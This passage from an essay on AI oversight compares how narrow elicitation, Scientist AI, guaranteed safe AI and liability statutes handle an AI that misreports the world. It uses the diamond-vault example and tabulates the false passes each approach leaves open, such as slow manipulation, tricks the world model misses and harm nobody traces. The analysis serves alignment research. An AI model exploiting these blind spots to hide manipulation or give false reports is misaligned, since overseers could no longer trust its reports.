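Christiano and colleagues concede that narrow elicitation can't catch everything. Suppose Alice asks Bob to pick a number from 1 to 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain have nudged a neuron. People have no explanation for such choices beyond chance, so the AI may say Bob picked 7 by chance and still meet the standard. It needn't mention the machines, which could take control of Bob's brain but have done little so far. A virus that slowly changed people's values, with few visible effects at first, could go unreported in the same way. They hope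 to deal with such subtle manipulation by comparing many possible futures rather than by asking the AI to report it. Developers would first need a reporter that answers even the narrow questions honestly, and nobody has shown how to guarantee one.

### What each approach leaves open

The alternatives all remove the reward for a false picture as such, but each has to get its information about the world from somewhere:

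| Approach | What people must define | What somebody must measure or infer | False passes that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility over the AI's model | Which part of the model stands for the diamond | Enough about the vault to keep the model accurate | Thefts the model fails to predict; a criterion linked to the footage by mistake |
| Guaranteed safe AI | A precise specification and a world model it applies to | Whether the model covers everything relevant | Harms missing from the specification; tricks missing from the model |
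| Scientist AI | A question with a clear meaning | The causes behind the data, including why people say what they say | Questions linked to the wrong part of a theory; dangers it underestimates |
| California's statute | Kinds and amounts of harm | Whether the harm happened and whether a model contributed | Harm that nobody discovers or traces to a model |
| Narrow elicitation with delegation | The ordinary explanation for what people see | An honest answer about whether that explanation holds | Slow manipulation, and interference that people would put down to chance |
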